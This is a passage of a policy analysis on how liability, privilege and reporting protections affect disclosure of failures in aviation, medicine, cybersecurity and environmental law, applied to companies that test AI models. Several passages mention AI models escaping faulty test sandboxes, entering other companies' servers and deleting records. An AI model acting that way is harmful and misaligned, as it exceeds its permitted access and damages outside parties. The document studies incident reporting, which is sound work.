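A European directive of 2003 required all member states to have mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. The current rule is *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*. Its Article 16 forbids employers to penalise employees or contracted staff on the basis of what a reporter disclosed, whether they filed the report or were mentioned in it. The ban also applies to "the organisation for which the services are provided", so a client can't penalise a contractor's staff either.

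The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or cases where someone showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second exception is close to what Marx calls recklessness and leaves ordinary negligence protected.

The European Commission (2020) reviewed the regulation after five years and credited it with making reports more numerous and more complete. However, the Commission had proposed the law itself, and a law that requires reporting should be expected to produce reports. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, monitors reporting rates as an indicator of changes in safety culture. Used that way, a high count suggests that people are willing to report, although it may look like a sign of poor safety.

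### Why more reports need not mean more failures

Amy Edmondson, an organisational behaviour researcher, ran into this problem in a study of medication errors published in 1996. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but those units had more errors on record. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, as summarised by Psych Safety, covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. They had a rank correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

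Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

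The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing errors by source. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them, and 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. This pattern would be expected if good managers increased reporting rather than mistakes. But eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

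The number of reports is the number of failures multiplied by the share that somebody notices and the share of those that somebody reports. Suppose an evaluator has 100 leaks a year, notices half and reports a fifth of those, which makes 10 reports. After a reform, it has 80 leaks, notices 60% and reports half of those, which makes 24 reports. The number of reports has more than doubled, although the evaluator has a fifth fewer leaks.

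A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) described how reports under a business aviation safety programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It listed better safety, the season and lower participation as possible explanations.

Other figures can sometimes show whether a change in reports reflects a change in incidents or in people's willingness to report them. After a safety campaign in late 2002, reported runway incursions (an aircraft entering a runway when it shouldn't) by Danish private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Total Danish reports stayed fairly steady over those years, so the fall probably wasn't due to a general loss of interest in reporting. The campaign may well have caused the initial rise by prompting people to report.

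Nørbjerg warned that the safest companies would look unsafe at first because they were willing to collect more reports. After the first Danish figures came out, most of the media were more interested in how dangerous flying seemed than in the new reporting system. AI labs face the same risk, because a lab that has disclosed no break-ins may have run safer tests than Anthropic or may have searched less.

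### Applying this to a company that tests AI

Aviation mainly protects individuals who report errors. Similar protections could help inside an AI evaluation company, where an engineer who notices that nobody has switched on the isolation controls may keep quiet if reporting it could get them fired. But once the engineer has told a manager, the company has to decide whether to tell its client, and a promise not to discipline staff doesn't protect the company from losing the contract.

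NASA saw a similar weakness in reporting programmes run by individual airlines. Worries about liability can distort an investigation, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses it or helps a competitor. Most of these programmes still share their data with the national system, so commercial rivalry doesn't rule out sharing. An airline's report is hard to trace because the company's name is removed and there are thousands of others. An AI evaluator would find it much harder to stay anonymous because few companies do this work, and many people in the field could guess the source of a report about an unreleased model and a fictional company that shared a real company's name.

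Article 16 comes closest to the outsourced case because it restrains the client as well as the employer, but it protects individuals rather than companies. Under a similar rule, a lab could not insist that its evaluator remove the engineer who had reported a leak, but it could probably still give the next contract to one of the evaluator's rivals. Sending AI incident reports to a neutral recipient would not prevent this either if the lab later learned who had reported.

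Aviation's exclusions would also leave the most serious AI incidents unprotected. The American system gives no immunity for accidents, and a break-in that deletes a company's records is closer to an accident than to a near miss. The event can't stay anonymous either, because the victim needs to know whose test it was and what the model took. The FAA waives only its own penalties and can't block a victim's lawsuit. Medicine has more evidence on the threat of lawsuits.

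The model fits better when a test environment leaks but no outsider is harmed. Such a leak leaves no victim to notify and creates little liability, but other evaluators could learn from it. Denmark's system had already collected 40 reports of runway incursions by the time of the Milan collision. A Naviair task force studied the problem and found ambiguous signs and lighting at some airports. Anthropic found several faulty sandboxes in its own tests, so AI testing may have many harmless leaks even though few incidents are known.

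AI evaluators also depend less on people reporting their own errors. NASA asks pilots what happened because often nobody else can explain an error, whereas an AI test normally leaves a transcript that its holder can search without anyone's cooperation, so reading the records is relatively more important than in aviation. But a transcript shows only what the model did. An investigator still has to ask the people who were supposed to switch on the isolation controls why nobody did.

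## Does the threat of malpractice suits keep medical errors hidden?

*Apology laws and malpractice liability* (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020) reports that defence lawyers and insurers traditionally advised American doctors not to tell patients about mistakes. The advice assumes that disclosure leads to lawsuits. Many people also conclude that doctors would be open about their errors if patients couldn't sue, but that claim needs separate evidence. Disclosure might add little to malpractice costs even though doctors fear it, or it might add a lot while doctors keep quiet mainly for other reasons.

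Most of the research is about the first claim, because insurers keep records of malpractice claims and payments. Nobody has a comparable record of the errors that patients never hear about, so researchers usually ask doctors what they have done or would do. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (Ross and Newman, 2021) describes a survey of 338 US physicians in which 95% felt obliged to tell a patient about a harmful error. Only 41% said they had ever disclosed a minor error, and 5% a major one. These figures overstate how often doctors stay silent, since some had presumably never made a major error. But they suggest that many doctors don't disclose errors they believe they should.

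### Disclosure with an early offer in Michigan

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation of a claim found a medical error. If it found none, the hospital explained why and defended the case. By February 2003 it was also looking for injuries through reports from staff, patients and families, and using what it learned to improve safety.

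In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the program began.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
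| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that received compensation | 50.5% | 42.8% |

In the first two rows, "after" starts in February 2003, when the full programme began, and in the other rows it starts in July 2001. The fall in lawsuits is the clearer result, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 78%, compared with 5% to 56% for the fall in all claims. Claims that never became lawsuits did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

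The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The state had also limited damages and tightened the rules for lawsuits in 1994. The hospital's claims rate was more than 25% below its own actuaries' forecast, but a forecast is a weak substitute for a comparison hospital. The study is evidence that a hospital can disclose errors and offer compensation without paying more overall, but it is much weaker evidence that disclosure caused the savings.

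According to the study's appendix, staff and others reported 2,660 incidents to the hospital's risk managers in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. Reports rose even though they could now lead the hospital to admit fault to a patient, which might have discouraged staff from reporting. Something other than the programme was evidently encouraging reports as well, because they had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before the programme existed, and the largest later jump came in 2005, two years after it was complete. The figures count only incidents reported to the hospital, not what the hospital told patients.

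Michigan employed nearly all its doctors and owned the company that insured them, so one organisation could investigate, admit fault and pay. An AI lab and its evaluator would have to agree on all three, possibly with two insurers involved. The hospital also usually settled in its own name, which kept individual doctors out of the national database of malpractice payments. That protected their reputations as well as their money, so even a clear rise in disclosure would not have shown the effect of liability alone.

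### Did later programmes do as well?

Other hospitals have since adopted similar schemes, usually called communication-and-resolution programmes. At Erlanger Health System in Tennessee, which started one in 2009, claims fell by 66%, defence costs by 51% and the time to close a case by 53%, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The study covered 12 years at a single health system, and its figures, like Michigan's, are before-and-after changes.

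A 2025 study with a better comparison found that after a Tennessee hospital started a programme, its claims fell by 42% and its defence costs by 58% relative to the rest of the state (Lesaca, 2026, *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits*). Comparing the hospital with the rest of the state accounts for changes that affected every hospital, such as new laws, but not for other changes at the hospital itself.

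The Massachusetts results were more modest. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that hospitals mostly followed the programme's steps and that only 5% of the events it handled led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. About 91% of events did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment for those that did was $75,000.

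*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the programme with trends at similar hospitals that had not. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the hospitals with the programme. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, called this the most robust evidence so far in favour of such programmes, because earlier studies had lacked a control group.

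In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz alleged that the study contained three major methodological errors. LeCraw had led the Erlanger study, which found much larger benefits. Four of the Massachusetts researchers answered each criticism in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* and said they had not intended a causal analysis. The critics welcomed that statement in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*. So according to some of its own researchers, even the best-known controlled study doesn't establish what the programme caused. With only six hospitals in the programme, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

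Recent reviews are cautiously favourable. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, a rapid review from 2024, found five studies in this area, three of which reported fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling. It counted apology laws in the same category, which makes the total hard to interpret. A 2026 review that Lesaca described found that lawsuits, costs and settlement amounts fell or stayed the same, but it found little evidence about the effects on patients, staff or safety. The evidence is therefore weakest on whether patients learn of more errors.

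### Are hospitals disclosing everything?

The savings are a little suspicious, as a commentary from Boston University argues. Most patients harmed by negligence never sue, so a hospital that told all of them what had happened and offered them money should expect to pay more. The commentary suggests that some hospitals may use the programme for patients who would have claimed anyway and continue to ignore the rest.

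Suppose a hospital negligently injures 100 patients in a year. Five sue, costing the hospital $400,000 each, or $2 million in total. If it instead disclosed the errors to all 100 and paid each patient $75,000, it would spend $7.5 million, even if nobody sued. Early offers would save it money only if it made 26 or fewer. These figures are invented, but a hospital that discloses faithfully would need cheap settlements or few negligent injuries to save money.

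Michigan's results do not rule out the possibility that the hospital left some errors undisclosed. The number of claims it paid fell from about 53 a year to 32, although full disclosure should have brought forward patients who would otherwise never have claimed. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) acknowledged this concern but also offered more favourable explanations: better safety may have meant fewer injuries, some patients may have been satisfied with an honest explanation, and the hospital had stopped paying to get rid of weak claims. They could not separate these explanations or identify which claims had begun with a disclosure by the hospital.

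The problem would probably be worse in AI testing. A patient who leaves hospital with a new injury at least knows about the injury and where it happened, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing. If victims almost never claim without being told, an evaluator that tells them and offers to pay gives up nearly complete protection from claims, and it has few existing lawsuits on which to save money. The policy might therefore not pay for itself at a lab, even though it seems to have done so in Michigan.

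### Canadian doctors face fewer lawsuits

If liability is the main reason doctors stay silent about errors, doctors in a country with fewer lawsuits should be more open. Canada is a useful comparison because its medical training and practice resemble those of the United States, but its doctors face fewer lawsuits and its courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

In *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 physicians in Missouri, Washington and Canada, with a response rate of 62.9%. According to American Medical News (2006), the American Medical Association classified both states as being in a malpractice crisis at the time, so the contrast with Canada should have been strong, but attitudes and experiences were similar in the two countries. According to PSNet's summary, nearly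 all the doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, and how likely they thought a lawsuit was did not affect how likely they were to disclose. Gallagher thought the culture of medicine might matter much more than the threat of a lawsuit.

When the same team gave doctors descriptions of hypothetical errors, Canadian doctors tended to disclose somewhat more, so the legal system may have had some effect on what doctors would say even if it had little effect on what they believed. The type of error and the doctor's specialty mattered too. Only 32% of doctors would explicitly mention an error that the patient was unlikely to notice. Among medical specialists, 58% would explicitly mention the error, compared with 19% of surgeons. Both groups work under the same laws, although surgeons are sued more often.

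Doctors may describe themselves in the survey as more honest than they are, and if Americans exaggerated more than Canadians, the survey would miss a real difference. Canadian doctors can also still be sued, and they may have picked up some American caution because they read the same journals and attend the same conferences. The comparison is good evidence that moderately reducing liability does not by itself make doctors much more open, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing liability altogether.

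### Laws that keep an apology out of court

Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia have passed narrower reforms called **apology laws**, which prevent a patient from using certain statements by a doctor as evidence in a malpractice case. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

Most state apology laws are partial, meaning they protect only expressions of sympathy. A jury won't hear that the doctor said "I'm sorry this happened", but it may hear that the doctor admitted giving the wrong drug. Full laws also protect admissions of fault, and Ross and Newman counted nine states that had them in 2020. Doctors can't always know beforehand how a court will read their state's law. Ohio's law protects an "apology", which one court decided in 2011 covered only sympathy, and a later decision held that the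 word covered admissions of fault too.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *Sorry Is Never Enough*, tested the partial apology laws using eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of US physicians in one specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. For the other doctors, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Advisory Board (2019) reported that claims against these doctors were 46% more likely to become lawsuits in states with an apology law.

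This is probably because a patient often knows much less than the doctor about what went wrong. Someone who develops an infection after an operation may already suspect the surgeon, but someone whose health declines over ten years of visits to the same doctor may not suspect anything until the doctor apologises. The law stops the patient from quoting the apology in court but not from acting on what it revealed, so the patient can still request the medical records, hire an expert and prove the case without it.

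A partial apology may be especially likely to have this effect. It suggests that something went wrong without explaining what, and patients who feel that a doctor is hiding something are more likely to sue. In *The Failure of "Sorry"*, McMichael (2018) argued that the laws encourage doctors to make poor apologies, and advised doctors not to apologise without training. In a 2024 survey that Lesaca cited, 78% of patients said they wanted an explanation and assurance that someone was acting to prevent the same harm, neither of which a partial law protects.

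The evidence is mixed. Two earlier papers by the economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that apology laws sped up settlements and reduced the average payment by about $32,000, or 13%, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Ho and Liu used the national database of malpractice payments, which covers every state and specialty but leaves out payments made by hospitals and claims that ended without a payment. The insurer's records include unpaid claims, which makes them better for counting lawsuits, but they cover a single unnamed specialty and end in 2011, so the 46% figure may not hold across medicine.

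An experiment might have avoided some of these problems. *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits in Cases of Perceived Medical Negligence* (2025) used both archival and experimental data. According to Lesaca's summary, physical and emotional harm strongly affected whether people considered suing, while a written apology made little difference. A written apology in a study may well move people less than one from a doctor they have known for years.

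More lawsuits do not necessarily mean that the laws failed patients. If an apology led a patient to discover real negligence and sue successfully, the error surfaced and the patient was compensated. The legislators' two aims, more honesty and fewer lawsuits, can conflict because patients may learn from an honest doctor that they have a claim. But if apologies led to lawsuits, doctors would eventually notice and would probably apologize less.

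A lab and an evaluator would face the same difficulty if they agreed not to use each other's admissions in a dispute. An engineer could more safely write "we left the network open" in an email to the lab, but the lab would then know which logs to examine. If the agreement protected only the email, the evaluator would be almost as exposed as before. The agreement also wouldn't bind the company whose server the model had entered.

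### Countries that compensate without proof of fault

New Zealand has gone much further. Since 1974 a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. Until 2005 some medical claims required a finding that a health professional had made an error. Parliament dropped that requirement, partly because it had set doctors against their patients.

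In Sweden, injured patients can claim compensation from insurance that healthcare providers must carry. Compensation depends mainly on whether better care could have avoided the injury, not on whether a particular doctor was negligent. Patients may still go to court, but few do. Swedish doctors often help their patients file claims, which would be unusual for an American doctor expecting a lawsuit.

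Both countries handle discipline separately from compensation, so a doctor whose error becomes known may still face an investigation, a critical report or the loss of a licence. In the earlier inequality, no-fault compensation removes most of L, the amount a doctor owes after reporting, but leaves R, the damage to reputation and career.

We can't measure how much reporting rose after these changes, because New Zealand and Sweden introduced their schemes in the 1970s, before hospitals collected incident reports in the modern way, and there is no reliable earlier figure for comparison. Later differences between countries could be due to staffing, culture or reporting rules. Many New Zealanders whose injuries qualify for compensation still never claim it, though their reasons may have nothing to do with a doctor's silence. There is therefore no proof in the two schemes that doctors become open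 once nobody can sue them, although they do show that a country can pay injured patients without first proving fault.

No-fault compensation also needs someone to pay. If labs and evaluators contributed to a fund for victims of tests that go wrong, a company whose data a model had deleted could recover its losses without proving who had left the network open. That would reduce disputes over who caused the incident, but the evaluator could still lose its client.

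### Protected reports under the Patient Safety Act

With the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the US Congress tried to encourage reporting without changing who pays for errors. The Act lets a hospital send reports and analyses of errors to a **patient safety organisation**, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The material is confidential, and patients generally can't obtain it or use it in a lawsuit. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith.

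The protection doesn't extend to the original medical records, so a patient can still find out what happened and sue. An equivalent rule in AI testing would protect an evaluator's analysis of why a test leaked but leave the transcripts and network logs available to the victim. That distinction can be hard to apply, and hospitals and patients have repeatedly gone to court over whether a particular document was an ordinary record or a protected one.

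Participation under the Patient Safety Act is voluntary, and hospitals joined at different times, often with other safety projects under way. No controlled study appears to have measured whether the Act itself increased reporting. Like the aviation system, the Act sends reports to a neutral body. The aviation regulator can also waive a pilot's penalty, but the Act does not reduce what a hospital owes. It also does not ensure that patients hear about errors, so a hospital could report every error to its patient safety organisation without telling any of the patients it harmed.

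### How much of the silence is about lawsuits?

No study measures how much each cause contributes to doctors' silence about errors, and the causes overlap. A lawsuit is a public accusation, and an insurer normally pays, so a doctor who fears being sued may worry more about shame or reputation than about money.

*The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals on the disclosure of adverse events* (2020), a systematic review of interview studies, identified fear of legal liability as one of several kinds of barrier to disclosure. Some staff believed that even a straightforward account would lead to a lawsuit, though others in a British study thought families were more understanding when staff were honest. English law requires that patients be told about serious incidents, and official policy is that saying sorry is not an admission of liability. Even so, *How does law and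 policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England to respond to harm experienced by patients* (2026) found signs that individuals may feel discouraged from apologising.

Even if nobody could sue, other barriers to disclosing errors would remain. According to Ross and Newman, doctors worry about losing the patient's trust and their colleagues' respect, and may be too upset to have the conversation. Less experienced doctors are also less likely to disclose. *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills* notes that both practising doctors and trainees have blamed inadequate training. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, add that people tend to play down a mistake and hope the problem will go away.

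Liability therefore seems to be a cause of doctors' silence, but probably not the largest. The best evidence for this is the similarity between American and Canadian doctors, though it comes only from a survey. Edmondson's study of hospital units also supports this, since openness varied widely between units in the same two hospitals, where the law was the same. Reputation, shame and lack of practice together probably explain more than liability does, but nobody has measured them well enough to rank them.

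Financial liability may explain more of the silence at a company that tests AI models than it does among doctors. The company's engineers can feel ashamed of an error, but managers and lawyers, whose job is to consider liability, usually decide whether to tell a client or a victim. The company may also have to pay part of the loss itself, which a doctor seldom does. The medical studies may therefore understate how much a change in liability would affect what the company discloses. They are a better guide to whether an engineer who finds the open connection will tell a manager.

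## How do legal privilege, audit immunity and gag clauses change what companies disclose?

An American company that has been hacked often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires the technical investigators. This arrangement may keep the findings out of court through **legal privilege**, which takes two main forms in the United States. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants whom the lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product protection covers documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

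Neither form of privilege covers the underlying facts. A victim who sues can usually obtain the logs even if the expert's analysis of them stays private. If an AI test went wrong, a victim might therefore get the transcripts and network records but not the evaluator's explanation of why nobody had read them.

### Investigations without a written report

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in twenty, because it would have to record "all the screw ups".

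When lawyers did want a report, they usually helped to write it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to calling a particular server vulnerable in a report. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. If an investigator lists nine repairs and the client makes only three, the victims of a later attack can use the list as evidence of negligence.

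Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good. The worst failures were therefore the least likely to be fully documented, although other companies could probably learn the most from them.

The company's own staff also lost information. Many lawyers thought it was enough to pass on recommendations by phone, but investigators pointed out that employees leave the company and that technical advice can be hard to give aloud. One said that a client blocking 7,000 internet addresses would need the list in writing. On some calls, the employees who knew the network best had to leave the call once they had answered the lawyers' questions.

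Outsiders learned even less. Insurers almost never received written findings from investigations they had helped pay for, and one broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs. A regulator said that most of the time nobody wrote a report any more. Companies whose data or services depended on the hacked firm often got short oral updates limited to basic facts. An AI lab that received only a phone call from its evaluator would struggle to work out which of its other tests had used the same faulty network.

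Commercial pressure added to the secrecy. Investigators depended on a small number of law firms for future cases, and one investigator said that people in the business were more afraid of upsetting the lawyers than the client. An evaluator that depends on a few large customers could face similar pressure, even if no lawyer is involved.

The practice is probably real and fairly widespread among specialists, because the lawyers described conduct that doesn't flatter them and the investigators gave much the same account. But Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledged that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or prove what caused it. The researchers also didn't interview the hacked companies' own general counsels.

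It may also be excessive. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits get far enough for the parties to exchange documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suspected that some specialist law firms exaggerate the danger because doing so keeps them in charge of the response.

### The Capital One ruling

Many of the lawyers said they had become more cautious after a case about the bank Capital One. In July 2019 the bank confirmed that someone had accessed data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate and report on breaches. Four days after the bank hired Debevoise, all three signed a new agreement that covered the same services on the same payment terms. The main difference was that Mandiant would take instructions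 from the law firm and send its report there first.

Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One refused, arguing that the report was work product. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld a magistrate judge's order to hand it over. The court applied a test with two parts:

1. Was a lawsuit a real likelihood, and not merely a possibility, when Mandiant wrote the report?
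2. Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit?

The answer to the first question was clearly yes, which favoured the bank. But the bank couldn't show, as the second required, that the report would have been different. The old and new contracts described the same work. Capital One had first paid for the work from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense, and later relabelled some of its payments as legal costs. The report had also gone to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and an outside accountant.

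The court treated this wide circulation as evidence that the bank needed the report for business reasons. It didn't hold that sharing the report had destroyed an existing protection. The distinction makes little practical difference to a company planning its next investigation, because the more people who can use a report to fix problems, the harder it becomes to argue that it was prepared for litigation.

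Capital One warned that the decision would encourage companies to stop keeping investigators on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The court answered that companies could use different vendors, separate contracts or separate teams.

The day after the ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) also advised companies to consider whether they needed a report at all and, if they did, to limit who saw it outside the legal department. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quoted similar advice and objected that it would make investigations less useful. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now produced none. Victims of later breaches may therefore have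 no report to request, unlike Capital One's customers, who won access to one.

Courts have continued to order disclosure. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a 2021 case in which a company commissioned a separate report through its lawyers, but the court refused to protect it because the company had used it for business purposes. In a 2024 case about Samsung, a court ordered disclosure of the technical findings but protected a memorandum containing the lawyers' own impressions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*.

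Under the Capital One test, an evaluator whose AI testing contract required a report after every escape would find it hard to argue that it wrote the report only because of a lawsuit. That would help a victim who sued, but it would also give both companies a reason to leave the requirement out of the contract. Courts elsewhere may apply different tests, so neither company could be sure in advance whether a report would stay private.

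### Do people need privilege to investigate honestly?

Defenders of privilege usually argue that people speak more frankly when nobody can use their words against them. One lawyer in the interview study said that a company needs candour to improve its security, but that a frank assessment could become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". Early theories can be wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the break-in had started earlier. Anthropic also revised its first explanation of its models' behaviour. Investigators who expect every early guess to be read out in court may stop writing their guesses down, which makes it harder for colleagues to correct them.

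Some evidence goes against the strongest form of this argument. Companies can rarely claim privilege for security assessments they commission before an attack, but most interviewees thought companies commissioned them anyway, because preventing a break-in was worth the legal risk. The lack of privilege did seem to affect what assessors wrote. Some lawyers removed alarming language, and one told assessors to leave a particularly bad report as a draft. Without privilege, then, companies may still look for problems but describe them less plainly.

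Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a stronger privilege to encourage candour. It would cover a company's response to a breach whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company wouldn't lose it by sharing the findings with insurers, regulators or business partners. In return, the law would require companies to disclose specific evidence about the breach. The proposal aims to protect people's analysis without hiding what happened, much as the Patient Safety Act tries to do for hospitals. It would work only if the law also specified which evidence companies had to collect, because they can't disclose logs they didn't keep.

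The payment card industry already requires by contract that a certified investigator examine any breach involving card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council. After the retailer Target suffered a breach in 2013, it had one investigation for the card companies and another for its lawyers. A court later protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure, while Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the one for the card companies. A contract can therefore require someone to write an account of the failure, even if the company also seeks private advice. The interviewed lawyers generally considered two investigations too expensive for ordinary breaches.

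### The EPA's reward for reporting violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995, and revised it in 2000, to encourage companies to report their own violations in return for lower penalties. The agency's civil penalties generally include an amount based on the gravity of the violation and an amount that recovers what the company saved by not complying. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity-based amount, according to EPA (2021). The agency can still collect the savings, so that companies don't profit from breaking the rules.

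The main conditions are that the company

- finds the violation voluntarily, through an audit or another systematic check,
- reports it promptly, generally within 21 days,
- does so before the government or a private plaintiff would have found it anyway, and
- corrects the problem, usually within 60 days, and prevents it from happening again.

A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify and not to routinely request their audit reports. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

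This is a form of **audit immunity**, which reduces or removes the penalty for a violation a company reports. **Audit privilege** keeps the audit report out of court or away from regulators. The EPA has consistently refused to grant audit privilege, but more than twenty states have passed laws that provide privilege, immunity or both.

A company earns the EPA's discount by telling the agency about a violation, whereas sharing a privileged report can weaken the claim to privilege. The wide circulation of Capital One's report, for example, counted against the company's claim. Privilege alone would give an evaluator no reason to report anything. An evaluator could in principle have both protections, with a discount for reporting the facts of an escape and privilege for its lawyers' advice about who might sue.

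### Did the discount work?

Critics of the Audit Policy feared that it would protect polluters. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, modeled when they would be right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plant that doesn't invest in compliance has a 50% chance of breaking a rule, and inspectors catch one violation in five. Being caught costs $100,000, including repairs, so the plant expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $10,000. Under the new policy, an audit costs $2,000 and a reported violation costs $8,000, including repairs, so auditing and reporting cost $2,000 + 0.5 × $8,000 = $6,000 on average.

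| Cost of full compliance | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Complies | Complies |
| $8,000 | Complies | Audits, reports and repairs |
| $15,000 | Takes its chances | Audits, reports and repairs |

The plant in the last row now finds and fixes violations that it used to ignore, but the one in the middle row used to comply and now saves money by breaking the rule and confessing. The policy can therefore lead to more repairs but less compliance, unless inspections or fines also change. Making violators hand over what they saved by not complying helps to prevent this. A late repair may be almost as good as compliance if the violation is a missing form, but it is a poor substitute if an AI model has already deleted a company's records.

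Stafford compared compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the policy and found no significant evidence that it had changed overall compliance, which gave little support to either the policy's critics or its supporters. One possible reason is that companies mostly reported minor violations. She cited work by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who used enforcement records from 1994 to 1999 to compare violations reported under the policy with violations in general. Companies typically reported lapses such as failing to send the EPA a required document. They may have hidden their serious violations, but the policy's exclusions would also have kept some serious ones out of the figures.

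*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used a large dataset on users of the policy and found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. *Should you turn yourself in?* (Stafford, 2007) also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict this, since a discount is worth more to someone who expects to be caught. However, a case-control study of companies that did and didn't use the policy found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased its use.

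Facilities that reported violations received smaller fines, and Stafford found that they were also less likely to be inspected afterwards. This might encourage a company to confess to something small to avoid attention. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators did shift their attention away from companies that reported violations, but that those companies went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Companies choose whether to report, so the ones that did may already have been planning to improve. The study is therefore better evidence that reporting can help to identify conscientious companies than that it causes companies to improve.

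These studies provide better evidence about reduced penalties and enforcement than about privilege. Some sceptics expected the EPA's policy to have little effect because courts could use the audits against companies. Stafford's result is consistent with that view, but also with a penalty discount that was too small or inspections that were too rare. The findings on immunity and inspections suggest that a lab offering its evaluator lenient treatment for prompt reports should also check some of the evaluator's logs itself.

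### When the sponsor can block publication

Even after someone writes a full report, a contract can prevent its publication. Clinical trials are probably the closest parallel to outside AI testing. A drug company pays a university hospital to test a drug, supplies the drug and has a strong financial interest in the result. The contract often gives the company some control over what the researchers publish, and critics call the more restrictive terms **gag clauses**.

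Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert surveyed research administrators at 107 US medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005). More than 85% said their offices would reject a clause that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. They disagreed much more about less obvious forms of control:

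| Clause | Would allow | Would not allow | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
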